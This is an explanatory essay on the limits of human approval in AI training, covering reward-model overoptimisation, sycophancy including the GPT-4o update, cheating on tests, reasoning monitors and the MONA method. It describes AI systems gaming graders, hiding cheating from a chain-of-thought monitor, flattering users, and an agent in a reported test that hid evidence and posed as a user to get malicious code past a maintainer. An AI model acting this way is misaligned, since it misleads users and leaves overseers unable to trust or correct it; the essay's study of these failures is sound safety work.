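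A heating engineer who saw only the report would do no better than the owner. Developers who know what the raters could see can treat each rating as a judgement of that evidence. According to Lang and colleagues, this is sometimes enough to recover what raters really value, up to a constant that doesn't affect any choice. In other realistic cases, some ambiguity remains no matter how much feedback raters give. For example, if a good repair and a bad one produce identical photographs, ratings of the photographs cannot distinguish them.

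### When the reward model is the weak point

A reward model makes errors of its own, even when it learns from a perfectly reliable rater. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured these errors at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

Asking people to rate answers throughout such an experiment would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model instead, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against one of the small models and measured how the gold score changed.

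The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. The simplest way to optimise is to generate $n$ answers and keep the one that the small model likes best. For this method the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here $d$ measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. If, for illustration, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, the gold score is 0.83 with 10 answers to choose from. It peaks at 1.00 with about 150 answers, falls to 0.95 with 1,000, and returns to zero with 24 million, which is no better than taking the first answer.

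This is the same overestimate that the earlier search through AlphaGo's moves produced, measured here in a language model. The gold score declined less with larger reward models and more training comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than guessing. Reinforcement learning produced a curve of similar shape that followed a different formula. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping training early, and did not raise the gold score at a given distance from that model.

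The pattern also appears with human judges. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarise online posts. As they optimised harder against the reward model, human judges first liked the summaries more and then less, even as the predicted reward went up.

Christiano was more hopeful about mistakes of this kind because people can see them and retrain the reward model, whereas the robot hand's raters would have kept approving the trick.

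### Answers people like to hear

Raters can also approve of a bad answer because they enjoy it. A model trained on their approval can then learn to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, which researchers call sycophancy.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in five leading chatbots of the time (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). When a user questioned a correct answer, the chatbots often apologised and changed it. To find out why, the researchers analysed about 15,000 human comparisons of the kind developers train on. Agreement with the user's stated beliefs was among the features that best predicted which answer people preferred.

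The same team wrote sycophantic and truthful replies to people who held a common misconception. The reward model behind Claude 2, a 2023 chatbot, scored the sycophantic reply higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It did much better when the truthful reply also explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic reply higher almost half the time. Wen and colleagues point out that the model that wrote the replies for the human part of this work was told to deceive, so that part shows what people will accept rather than what training produces. Human approval is also only part of the cause, since Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began.

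In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had ordinary people talk to chatbots about conflicts in their own lives. Those who got a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again, so training a chatbot on those ratings would make it more flattering.

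Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a frank account of how OpenAI came to release the update.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was an extra reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, the new model's automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it gave more weight to the users' response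 and released the model.

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see problems with the model's behavior, and on Monday it began restoring the old version. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a fuller account a few days later, the company said that releasing the update had been the wrong decision.

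The user trial was unlikely to reveal the sycophancy because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which reward much the same qualities as the new training signal. The expert testers instead judged the model against OpenAI's written description of how it should behave. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and doesn't say how much of the sycophancy came from training on thumbs data.

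An average rating can also hide the fact that some users are being misled. Williams, Carroll and colleagues, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Someone who sampled a few conversations at random would probably have found nothing wrong.

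### Time, skill and information

These cases have different causes, and better raters would fix only some of them. In the reading test of Wen and colleagues, people had too little time. The people rating the robot hand lacked information about depth, which more time would not have given them. The professionals who watched Move 37 could see the whole board but lacked the skill to evaluate the move.

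| What raters lack | Likely remedy | Would more skilled raters help? |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Longer limits, fewer ratings | Somewhat, because they work faster |
| Information | Another camera, full records, access to sources | Only if they know what to ask for |
| Skill | Experts, training, assistants | Yes, as long as someone has the skill |

Casper, Davies and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey of more than 250 papers. They call a problem tractable if developers could address it while still using RLHF, and fundamental if it requires another approach. The survey classes partial information and mistakes from limited time or attention as tractable, but treats the difficulty of judging hard tasks and the fact that systems can mislead their judges as fundamental.

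The distinction between lacking time and lacking information is less firm than those labels suggest. A developer can pay raters to spend longer on each rating, but this makes every rating more expensive, and Gao and colleagues found that reward models need thousands of comparisons. Missing information is easy to supply when raters only need a second camera. But when an AI agent has taken 10,000 steps on a computer, the rater has to get the information by reading the log, and the shortage is again one of time.

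Programmers may miss errors in code for more than one reason. In a 2023 study, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions with answers written by people. About half of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Programmers in a small user test overlooked the errors 39% of the time, and often liked the answers for being thorough and well written. Some may have lacked the knowledge to spot a mistake, and others may not have tried the code. None of the experiments described here separated these explanations. To do that, a researcher would have to give the same people more time, then more evidence, then expert training, and see which reduced the false approvals.

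Sycophancy doesn't fit this scheme well, because a user who clicks thumbs-up on a flattering reply may have all the time, information and skill needed to judge its accuracy. The user is rating how pleasant the reply was, which is not what the developer wants to know. Raters whose job is to judge accuracy would help, and OpenAI has since said it will give more weight to its expert testers.

### AI graders

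Replacing human raters with AI models mostly solves the shortage of time, since an AI grader can read a 5,000-token passage in seconds. But AI graders have their own weaknesses, including some tricks that fool them but are too crude to fool a person.

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues asked AI graders whether an answer matched a reference solution. Several well-known models, including GPT-4o, sometimes accepted an answer that consisted only of a colon or an opening phrase promising a step-by-step solution. The researchers discovered this when a training run collapsed. The model they were training had learned to produce such openings, which earned the reward, instead of solving the problems.

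Giving the grader more evidence can help, until that evidence is used to train the model. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The model wrote out its reasoning before acting, and often wrote that it was going to cheat. A weaker model that read this reasoning caught far more of the cheating than one that saw only the actions and results.

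The researchers then penalised the policy whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. With enough of this training, the policy kept cheating but stopped mentioning it, so the monitor could still read the reasoning but got much less information from it. The robot hand's white lines did not have this weakness because the hand could not alter them. An extra source of information therefore stays useful longest if the system can't change it, or if developers use it for checking but not in the reward.

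### Where approval still works

Approval has been a good guide on everyday requests. The standard evidence is InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to compare answers to requests like those its customers sent, such as drafting, summarising and answering questions. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

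The InstructGPT models improved in truthfulness as well as style. On tasks that required using only the supplied text, they made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On a test built around popular misconceptions, they gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. Contractors could usually tell a good answer from a bad one on these tasks, though not always, and pairs of raters agreed about 73% of the time.

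The rerun by Chandna and colleagues suggests the same. They used a reward model trained on the preferences of Chatbot Arena visitors, who were not experts in reading comprehension. When the reward model was given the story, training against it made the answers much more accurate. OpenAI also wrote in its account of the April update that thumbs data is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

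The tasks given to AI systems have become harder to check, though. A contractor in 2022 could read a one-paragraph summary and the post it came from. By late 2026 the leading models often finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. A rater who has a few minutes for such a project is in much the same position as a reader with three minutes for 5,000 tokens. The evidence from 2022 still applies to short answers, but little can be inferred from it about such projects.

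### Christiano's warning

Christiano, whose 2017 paper introduced the method, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, he told the audience that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In Field's summary, part of the concern is that RLHF gives a system an incentive to get a high score instead of teaching it to help people, and that AI systems are learning to game the grading as they become more complex.

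Christiano's main example was a test by the UK AI Security Institute earlier that year. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude had submitted malicious code to a software project in order to complete its task. When the project's human maintainer stood in its way, the agent hid evidence of what it had done and posed as a user of the software to argue that the code was reasonable. This is a far more elaborate way to get past a reviewer than placing a hand in front of a camera. The test does not show that training on approval caused the behaviour, since the maintainer was an obstacle to the task and his opinion was not the agent's reward.

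He also said that AI systems can notice when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). The robot hand behaved the same way whether or not anyone was watching, so a single look from another angle would have exposed it. But a system that can tell when someone is grading it could do honest work when graded and something else the rest of the time. Giving raters more time, information and skill would then improve their ratings without revealing what the system does outside the test.

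According to Patel's (2026) summary in *Paul Christiano*, the introduction to a long interview, Christiano expects that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will work up to the next few generations of models. Beyond that, he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control. He hopes AI systems will find a solution while speeding up AI research. People would then have to decide whether to trust a solution they had not found themselves.

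## Should an AI be kept to actions its overseer understands?

Restricting an AI to actions its overseer understands may make sense for very capable systems, if people could neither detect a harmful plan nor undo its effects. Even the researchers who developed a method for doing this advise against using it on current systems. The method makes an AI's long-term plans more predictable, but it also rules out most moves like Move 37.

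Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compare the strategies that people can understand to the area lit by a spotlight. An AI trained on results can learn strategies outside that area, as AlphaGo did. Scalable oversight tries to enlarge the area. Their own method, MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), tries to train the AI so that it gains nothing by leaving it. The AI learns to optimise only one step ahead, and an overseer judges how useful each step will be in the longer term.

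### Tricks that need more than one step

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. For example, an AI that runs a warehouse might disable a stock sensor in the morning and report full shelves in the evening. Disabling the sensor earns nothing by itself, and the false report would fail if the sensor still worked. MONA does not prevent single-step reward hacking, in which one bad action earns the high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user.

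Farquhar and colleagues think that removing only the tricks that take several steps is still progress. A system has far more ways to fool an overseer over ten steps than over one. Its early steps can also corrupt the evidence that people use to judge the later ones, or lead to situations that no human has seen before. Developers can choose steps small enough to limit the damage that a single step can do. This argument is plausible, but it is not a measured result, and it depends on the size of a step. If one step is a day of unsupervised work on a computer, a lot can go wrong within it.

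### How MONA chooses an action

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose the action with the highest immediate reward plus expected later rewards:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a}\left( r(s_t,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k\ge 1}\gamma^{k}\, r(s_{t+k},a_{t+k})\right]\right)$$

The system's foresight comes from the sum of rewards. If disabling the sensor leads to a high reward in the evening, training makes disabling it more likely, whether or not anyone understands the connection.

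MONA removes the sum and puts the overseer's forecast in its place:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a}\left( r^{I}(s_t,a) + r^{A}(s_t,a)\right)$$

Here $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward, and $r^{A}$ is the approval reward, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The system can still learn long-term plans, because the overseer approves of actions that will be useful later, but it learns only plans whose steps look useful to the overseer. An overseer who sees no reason to disable a stock sensor will give that step a low score, even if they don't suspect a trick.

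Scoring each step is not enough to keep a model to actions its overseer understands. Developers who score a model's reasoning step by step usually still train it to maximise the total score. The model can then learn to take a step that looks slightly worse to the overseer because it helps a later step score well.

### Why the overseer must not wait for the results

The overseer's approval must not depend on the action's actual results. The overseer can ask the AI for an explanation, consult other AI models, or commission months of research into the likely consequences, but cannot carry out the action and then score it by the result. Otherwise, the overseer's score would again expose the AI to later rewards.

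A theorem by Farquhar and colleagues makes this more precise. They say an agent has a control incentive on something if it could get more reward by controlling it. In a causal diagram, this requires a path from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward used to train that action. Under ordinary training, such paths run to the end of the task, because the action $a_i$ affects the state $s_i$, which affects the next state, and so on up to the last step, $T$, and each of these states affects a reward used to train $a_i$. The agent therefore has a control incentive on every state and reward from step $i$ onwards. Under MONA, only $r_i^{I}$ and $r_i^{A}$ are used to train $a_i$, so the agent has a control incentive on those two rewards and on $s_i$, but not on the later states $s_{i+1},\ldots,s_T$ or the later rewards. If the overseer looked at $s_{i+5}$ before approving $a_i$, a path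 would run through that state to $r_i^{A}$, and the incentive to control it would return.

The theorem leaves the agent with an incentive to make its current action look good to the overseer. It also describes only the behavior that training rewards, so it doesn't guarantee that the trained system will behave that way.

In an experiment on loan decisions, a model given ordinary training learned to pass along applicants' nationality without a monitor noticing, but a model trained with MONA did not. The behavior returned when MONA's approval came from letting a frozen model finish the task.

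Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce the approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| How the overseer judges an action | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help if the overseer finished the task | Rejects plans the overseer could not carry out |
| Predicts its usefulness if the AI carries on | Rejects plans whose value the overseer cannot see |
| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may expect a high reward without revealing that it comes from a trick |
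| Finishes the task and looks at the result | The AI can nudge the overseer into completing a trick |
| Lets the AI finish the task in a simulator | Rewards any trick that works in the simulator |
| Lets the AI finish the task in the real world | Amounts to ordinary training |

They expect that it will often be right to predict how useful an action will be if the AI carries on, because people can approve of a plan they could not have produced or carried out themselves.

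### The easy tests

The most realistic experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024, on short programming problems. The model first read a problem and wrote ten tests for it. It then wrote a program, which it was told would have to pass those tests. This imitates cases where people rely on an AI to help measure its own work.

Another copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash scored the tests. It gave a test 1 point if the input was valid and the expected answer correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 otherwise. Its instructions did not include checking whether the tests covered the whole problem. The program's reward was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The tests' reward counted a tenth as much as the program's.

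A model can exploit this by writing tests that are correct but far too easy. If the problem is to count certain items in a list, the model can test only the empty list, for which the answer is 0, and then write a program that always returns 0.

The following invented numbers, which ignore the length penalty, show why the two methods lead to different results.

| | Thorough tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
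| Weighted reward for the tests | 0.095 | 0.090 |
| Reward for the program | 0.600 | 1.000 |
| Total | 0.695 | 1.090 |

Ordinary training compares the total rewards, so it favours the easy tests. When MONA trains the first step, it compares only the rewards for the tests, and the thorough tests earn slightly more. It then trains the model to write the best program it can for whatever tests it has.

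Farquhar and colleagues trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times. Ordinary training reached a higher training reward than MONA, but its programs did worse than MONA's on high-quality tests that the model had neither written nor trained on. Both methods used the same scores, and both models tried easy tests during training, but only ordinary training made those tests more common.

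The table also shows that the result depends on how the rater scores easy and thorough tests. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, an interview with one of MONA's developers, Daniel Filan pointed out that MONA would not favor either kind if the rater gave both exactly the same score. Lindner agreed, and said that the rater probably slightly preferred more thorough tests, although nobody had asked for this. He thinks this is a fair model of a human overseer, who may not be able to say what is wrong with ten near-identical tests but will find them odd. The team did not run a version that rewarded only correctness, so the experiment doesn't show how much MONA depended on that preference.

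The set-up was also artificial because the researchers told Gemini that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. They did this because Gemini was already so good at such problems that training could hardly improve it. They believe the prompt subtly changed how the model explored and learned. Lindner said the team had hoped for very realistic demonstrations but had not achieved them, partly because training language models over several steps was still difficult when the project began.

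### The blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues tested longer plans in a simple computer game. An agent moves around a grid, usually four squares by four, that contains two boxes and a hole. It earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every other step. The designers want the agent to push in only one box. A camera watches the hole along the bottom row, and the game ends when the camera sees a box go in. But if the agent first blocks the camera's view with one box, the game continues after the other goes in, and the agent can score twice.

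Suppose the intended solution takes 8 steps and the trick takes 20. The intended solution earns 0.93 and the trick earns 1.82, so an agent that plans far enough ahead will block the camera.

The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent looked. With a horizon of one step (MONA) and a perfect forecast from the overseer, the agent pushed in one box and stopped. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera more often. When they added random errors to the forecast, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably. Even with large errors, they could find a horizon at which it did well without cheating, but in a real task nobody would know that horizon in advance.

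They also trained neural networks on the game. Two of three ordinary training runs learned to block the camera, while the runs with MONA learned the intended behaviour. When the researchers started from a network that always cheated, MONA trained the cheating out of it, so its effect isn't limited to keeping an agent from discovering the trick.

The researchers calculated the overseer's forecasts in this game from a policy that already played exactly as they intended, so they did not have to find out what good approval looks like. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined what happens without that unusual advantage. Heath, an independent researcher, first confirmed the original contrast from the DeepMind team's released results, then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had to learn from examples. The new overseer used two simple models, one to predict the chance of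 intended behaviour and one to predict the chance of cheating, and rewarded the difference.

| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, from released results | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval, from released results | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best new run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The agent with a learned overseer never cheated, but it also usually failed at the task. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. It also trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. With longer training, the agent might have learned the task or learned to block the camera. The 0.0% in the last row is therefore weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The first two rows are not an independent replication, because Heath did not repeat the full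 neural-network training behind them.

### What MONA gives up

An AI trained with MONA should not learn harmful strategies that people can't understand, but it will not learn excellent strategies of that kind either. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a program trained this way could have found AlphaGo's Move 37, which relied on foresight that surprised people.

This doesn't limit the AI to what its overseer can do. Suppose the overseer can say exactly how much reward an expert would go on to earn after each possible action. The immediate reward plus this forecast is then the action's full value in the expert's hands, and an AI that always takes the action with the highest value does at least as well as the expert:

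$$V_{\text{MONA}}(s) \ge V_{\text{expert}}(s) \quad \text{for every state } s$$

In Go, such a program would consider every legal move, estimate how often the expert would win from the resulting position, and play the move with the highest estimate. It would never overlook a good move that the expert could have recognised.

But the forecast is based on the expert playing the rest of the game, so a move that only a superhuman player could follow up still gets a low score. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if the forecasts are based on perfect play. An overseer who could make such forecasts for Go would already know the best move in every position.

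For Go itself, the trade makes no sense, because the rules already score every game correctly. With the expert's scores from the earlier thought experiment, an agent trained with MONA would still choose the attractive blunder, since the blunder takes only one step.

Filan, who follows computer Go closely, doubts that Move 37 is the best example of what MONA would lose. Lee Sedol did not dismiss the move when he returned to the board, and Filan thought the commentators grasped some of its point once they saw it. A top professional might have given it a fairly high score, and Lindner agreed that a team of experts debating the move might have approved it. Filan thinks some opening moves that later programs introduced are better examples, because people see their value only after playing out about ten more moves.

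Filan also proposed measuring the loss by using the position judgements of a program about as strong as a good amateur as the approval, and seeing how much stronger than that program a MONA-trained one could become. Lindner called this a great proposal. He expects such training could produce play well above the overseer's level, since he often recognises good research ideas that he would not have had himself. Neither the original experiments nor Heath's extension tested this in Go.

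### Why its developers don't recommend it yet

Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the systems of 2025 with MONA because those systems could do only limited harm. When such a system cheats, people can usually notice and change the reward, while keeping any useful surprises that ordinary training finds. The researchers recommended more monitoring first. They developed MONA early so that people would understand its drawbacks before needing it.

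Monitoring becomes less reliable once developers use it in training. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to earn money by sending ransomware, which locks people's files until they pay. A scanner on outgoing messages would probably catch the ransomware. But if developers train the agent to avoid setting off the scanner, it may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. The researchers compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. OpenAI's experiment with a monitor that read a model's reasoning, described earlier, had a similar result. Under MONA, compressing the code would earn the agent no extra reward unless it looked useful to the overseer.

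They therefore suggest using MONA even now in special cases where developers can't tolerate a few disguised failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. They also expect the case for MONA to grow stronger as systems become more capable. In the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 test, the agent hid evidence from a software maintainer, which shows that deception over many steps is no longer confined to toy problems, though nobody has shown that MONA would have prevented it.

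The choice matters much less for chatbots than for agents that work for hours. Lindner points out that ordinary RLHF is already close to MONA, because it usually trains a model on one reply at a time. With an agent, a developer could check after an hour whether its approach looks sound, instead of letting it work for a day and scoring the result. Lindner would choose the longest step in which the system could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't reverse. For a system far more capable than people, that step might be very short.

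### Can approval reward a deceptive plan?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that looking one step ahead does not by itself prevent long-term deception. In his example, which Filan put to Lindner, an AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time for an overseer who wants a bestseller. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer imagines how the book will continue. If the AI is heading towards a gripping story full of pro-AI propaganda, the overseer may be won over by the imagined book, or may see that it will sell without recognising the propaganda. Either way, the overseer gives the first paragraph a high score, and training rewards the start of a manipulative plan.

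Ngo also made a mathematical argument. Take any approval score $M(s,a)$ and define an ordinary reward

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state. An agent that maximises the sum of these rewards ends up choosing the same actions as one that maximises $M$ a step at a time, because the subtracted term cancels the value of what comes next. So if the agent can't interfere with its own training, the short horizon makes no difference to which behaviour is best. Any safety has to come from how the overseer arrives at $M$.

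Lindner accepts that a deceptive policy could be optimal under MONA, but thinks training is unlikely to find it. Training changes a system in small steps, each of which has to raise the score at the time. A system that already had a complete manipulative plan could exploit the overseer's imagination, but one without a plan would have to find, by chance, a first step that the overseer liked.

Filan answered with a far-fetched story in which small steps lead to harm. An AI that designs chemicals happens to make one that leaves people slightly woozy and content. The overseer expects to approve of it later, takes that as a good sign, and approves it now. Training then favours chemicals that are a little more toxic each time. Lindner did not object to the logic but said the question was how often such things would happen.

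Lindner and Filan worked out that MONA is most at risk when the overseer can tell that a plan will succeed but not how. An overseer who doesn't foresee the high reward won't approve the action that leads to it, and one who foresees both the reward and the trick behind it will reject the action. Lindner thinks the risky case is rare for a person who thinks a plan through, and more likely for a prediction market, whose traders profit from being right about the outcome. Filan suggested a more ordinary case, in which the AI hands the job to another company or program, and the overseer can see that the contractor will meet its target but not how.

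This objection weakens the case for MONA but does not defeat it. An overseer who cannot imagine the rest of the novel cannot be misled by it, but also cannot tell a promising first paragraph from a dull one. If the overseer has better foresight, the AI becomes more useful, but its future actions also have more influence over today's score. No experiment has yet measured how quickly the risk of misleading the overseer grows as that foresight improves.

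Farquhar and colleagues don't claim that MONA is guaranteed to work. Each step toward a trick might happen to look best to the overseer. A system might also acquire goals from other parts of its training and act on them regardless of what MONA rewards. Nor does looking further ahead always earn a higher reward. In one small decision problem they constructed, an agent that looked one step ahead earned 91 points, while one that looked two steps ahead earned −91.

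### Actions that merely look good

MONA still rewards a system for impressing its overseer within a single step. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program that listed its own test inputs and returned the stored answer for each. Farquhar and colleagues discouraged this with the length penalty, which subtracted 0.002 from the reward for every character. At that rate, a real solution of 150 characters loses 0.30, while a 400-character list of answers loses 0.80. The penalty worked because the researchers knew about the trick and the trick happened to need more text than a real solution.

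When Farquhar and colleagues presented MONA online, a reader objected that training on such judgements would produce actions that look good to the judges but accomplish little. Rohin Shah, the senior researcher on the project, replied by describing an agent booking a restaurant table. A careless overseer might approve a click on "Menu" instead of "Book". The overseer would then see the wrong page and approve going back, so the agent would be inefficient but not useless. For this kind of work, Shah would let the overseer see the immediate effect of each click, a small exception to the rule against observing results.

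Shah's reply covers an agent of modest ability whose mistakes soon become obvious, but not an overseer who is wrong in the same way every time. Go experts who mark down every fifth-line shoulder hit would not correct themselves a move later, and under MONA they would never see the game results that might change their minds.

The same reader asked why companies weren't already using MONA if it worked. Shah replied that AI companies miss many things that would help them, and that MONA usually scores worse on the reward developers measure. That is true almost by definition, since ordinary training maximises that reward and MONA does not. In the programming experiment, the benefit showed up only on the held-out tests. A developer with equally good tests for a real product could see the same benefit, but could also use those tests to catch the cheating. A developer without such tests has the most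 to gain from MONA, but would see only a lower score and might lose customers to a competitor whose agent appeared to do better.

Sebastian Farquhar responds to this pressure by hoping that enough people would support AI that is good enough for what they want, rather than AI that is as powerful as possible. He calls this a gamble.

### The overseer inside the plan

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might resemble the brain, gives a separate reason for wanting approval to come before the results. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), he builds on an argument by Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. An agent that tries to maximise the approval it will receive later has a reason to deceive or even brainwash its overseer. If the agent instead rates each plan by what its overseer would think of the plan now, a plan to brainwash the overseer scores badly, because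 the present overseer hasn't been brainwashed and would be appalled. Christiano's approval-directed agent, introduced at the start, works this way.

Byrnes thinks people sometimes do the same. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could win Hugh's praise by tricking him into believing that Alex is honest, and might be sure he would get away with it. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines what Hugh would think of it, and it loses its appeal. Byrnes takes this to show that a very capable mind can work this way at least some of the time. It is less clear that an AI could be made to work this way reliably, since people who admire honesty still sometimes lie.

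MONA uses the overseer's approval to train the system, which may afterwards plan in ways nobody intended, whereas Byrnes describes an agent that consults its idea of the overseer whenever it considers a plan. That might involve billions or trillions of questions, too many for a person to answer. The agent would therefore need a learned imitation of the overseer, which could be wrong in ways the real person would not be.

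Even a perfect imitation of the overseer would know only what the overseer knows. Byrnes imagines an AI that is trying to invent a new technology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase he made up to stand for an idea no human has had yet. The overseer doesn't know what it means, so the imitation can't evaluate the plan. The AI will not invent much if the imitation rejects everything unfamiliar, but the imitation no longer provides any protection if it approves what it can't understand. Byrnes says he doesn't know how to solve either problem, and he doubts that Christiano's proposals for strengthening the overseer would work.

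One reader suggested rewarding the AI for explaining its idea until the imitation understands it, reasoning that the AI must have built the new concept from simpler ones. Farquhar and colleagues also allow the AI to explain an action before the overseer scores it. They warn that this makes single-step reward hacking more likely, because the AI can then raise its score with a persuasive explanation as well as with a good action.

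## Can AI assistants make a human judge strong enough?

AI assistants can help people judge work that they could not judge alone, but how much they help has varied widely between experiments. They have helped most when they could show the judge evidence that settled the question. In Go, two strong programs can provide this evidence by playing a disputed position to the end, when even a beginner can see who won. Few other questions can be settled by a final score, and an assistant may have good grounds for an answer but no reasons that a person can follow.

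### Splitting a task into parts

Suppose an AI has planned a six-week trip with forty bookings. Checking the plan properly would take ten hours, and the traveller has only one hour. The traveller could ask one assistant whether each connection leaves enough time, another whether the prices are fair, and a third whether the visas will arrive. A person could check any of these answers, and the traveller only has to combine them. Strengthening a judge in this way is called amplification.

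The assistants must be trustworthy too. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, explained Christiano's approach to this on the podcast AXRP (2021). Developers first train a model to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then works on the whole problem with copies of that model as assistants, and a second model learns to imitate the entire team. Next, the person works with copies of the second model, and so on. If the first model does an hour of human work and each team has ten assistants, the second model does about ten hours' worth and the third about a hundred. After $k$ rounds, the newest model does roughly $10^k$ hours' worth, although no person worked for more than one hour at a time.

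Leike and colleagues proposed a related method, recursive reward modelling, which replaces imitation with reward. The traveller first trains the visa and price checkers on approval, since their answers are easy to judge. The checkers then help the traveller judge whole itineraries, and those judgements train the planner. The finished planner can help someone evaluate a larger job, such as a travel company's programme for the year. A planner trained on reward may find a route that nobody on the team would have thought of, but the risk of reward hacking returns because it may also find a bad route that all the checkers miss.

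Both methods work only when a task's faults are visible in its parts. If every connection in the plan is reasonable but the whole trip is exhausting, each checker may correctly report that its part is fine.

### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

Christiano saw AlphaGo Zero as a working example of amplification, as he explained in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. The program's network learns to match a search that calls it many times and improves on its first guess. In Christiano's scheme, a model $A$ takes the place of the network, and many calls to $A$ take the place of the search:

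$$A_{k+1} \approx \text{Amplify}(A_k)$$

Each new model learns to give directly the answers that the previous model could reach only when called many times. This better model then makes the next round of amplification stronger.

This loop appealed to Christiano because it needs no reward function, and nobody knows how to write one that captures what people care about. If the first model is trying to do what people want, and each round preserves that aim, the final model should be trying to do it too. Christiano hoped that letting a well-meaning model think for longer would preserve the aim, but he did not think tree search would if a system used the search to pursue a simple goal in the real world.

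The comparison between AlphaGo Zero and amplification is weaker than it looks, because a simulated game of Go has a winner even when both sides play badly. Those results correct the network, but a model that consults copies of itself has no such check and may confirm its own mistakes. When readers raised this, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than amplification in general. *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* (AlexMennen, 2018) pointed out that people measure a Go program only by how well it plays. Its success therefore cannot show whether a system's aims survive as its abilities grow.

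### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky objected that a system built from well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning itself. He imagined copies of a person who each work for one day, start out knowing only arithmetic, and can learn some algebra by evening. Inventing an advanced method for training neural networks requires calculus. If enough of these copies could do it together, Yudkowsky suspected that they would be like clerks carrying out a computer program by hand. No clerk would understand the program well enough to see whether it served a good purpose, so the clerks' good intentions could not influence it.

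Christiano accepted that well-meaning agents can together carry out a harmful process. He replied that bad aims result from specific pressures, such as selecting whatever scores highest. He wanted to start with weak agents that had not been through such selection, combine them in ways that add ability without further selection of this kind, and repeat. He thought his real disagreement with Yudkowsky was about how far thinking can be divided into small pieces, and he hoped to settle it by finding simple tasks on which they expected different results.

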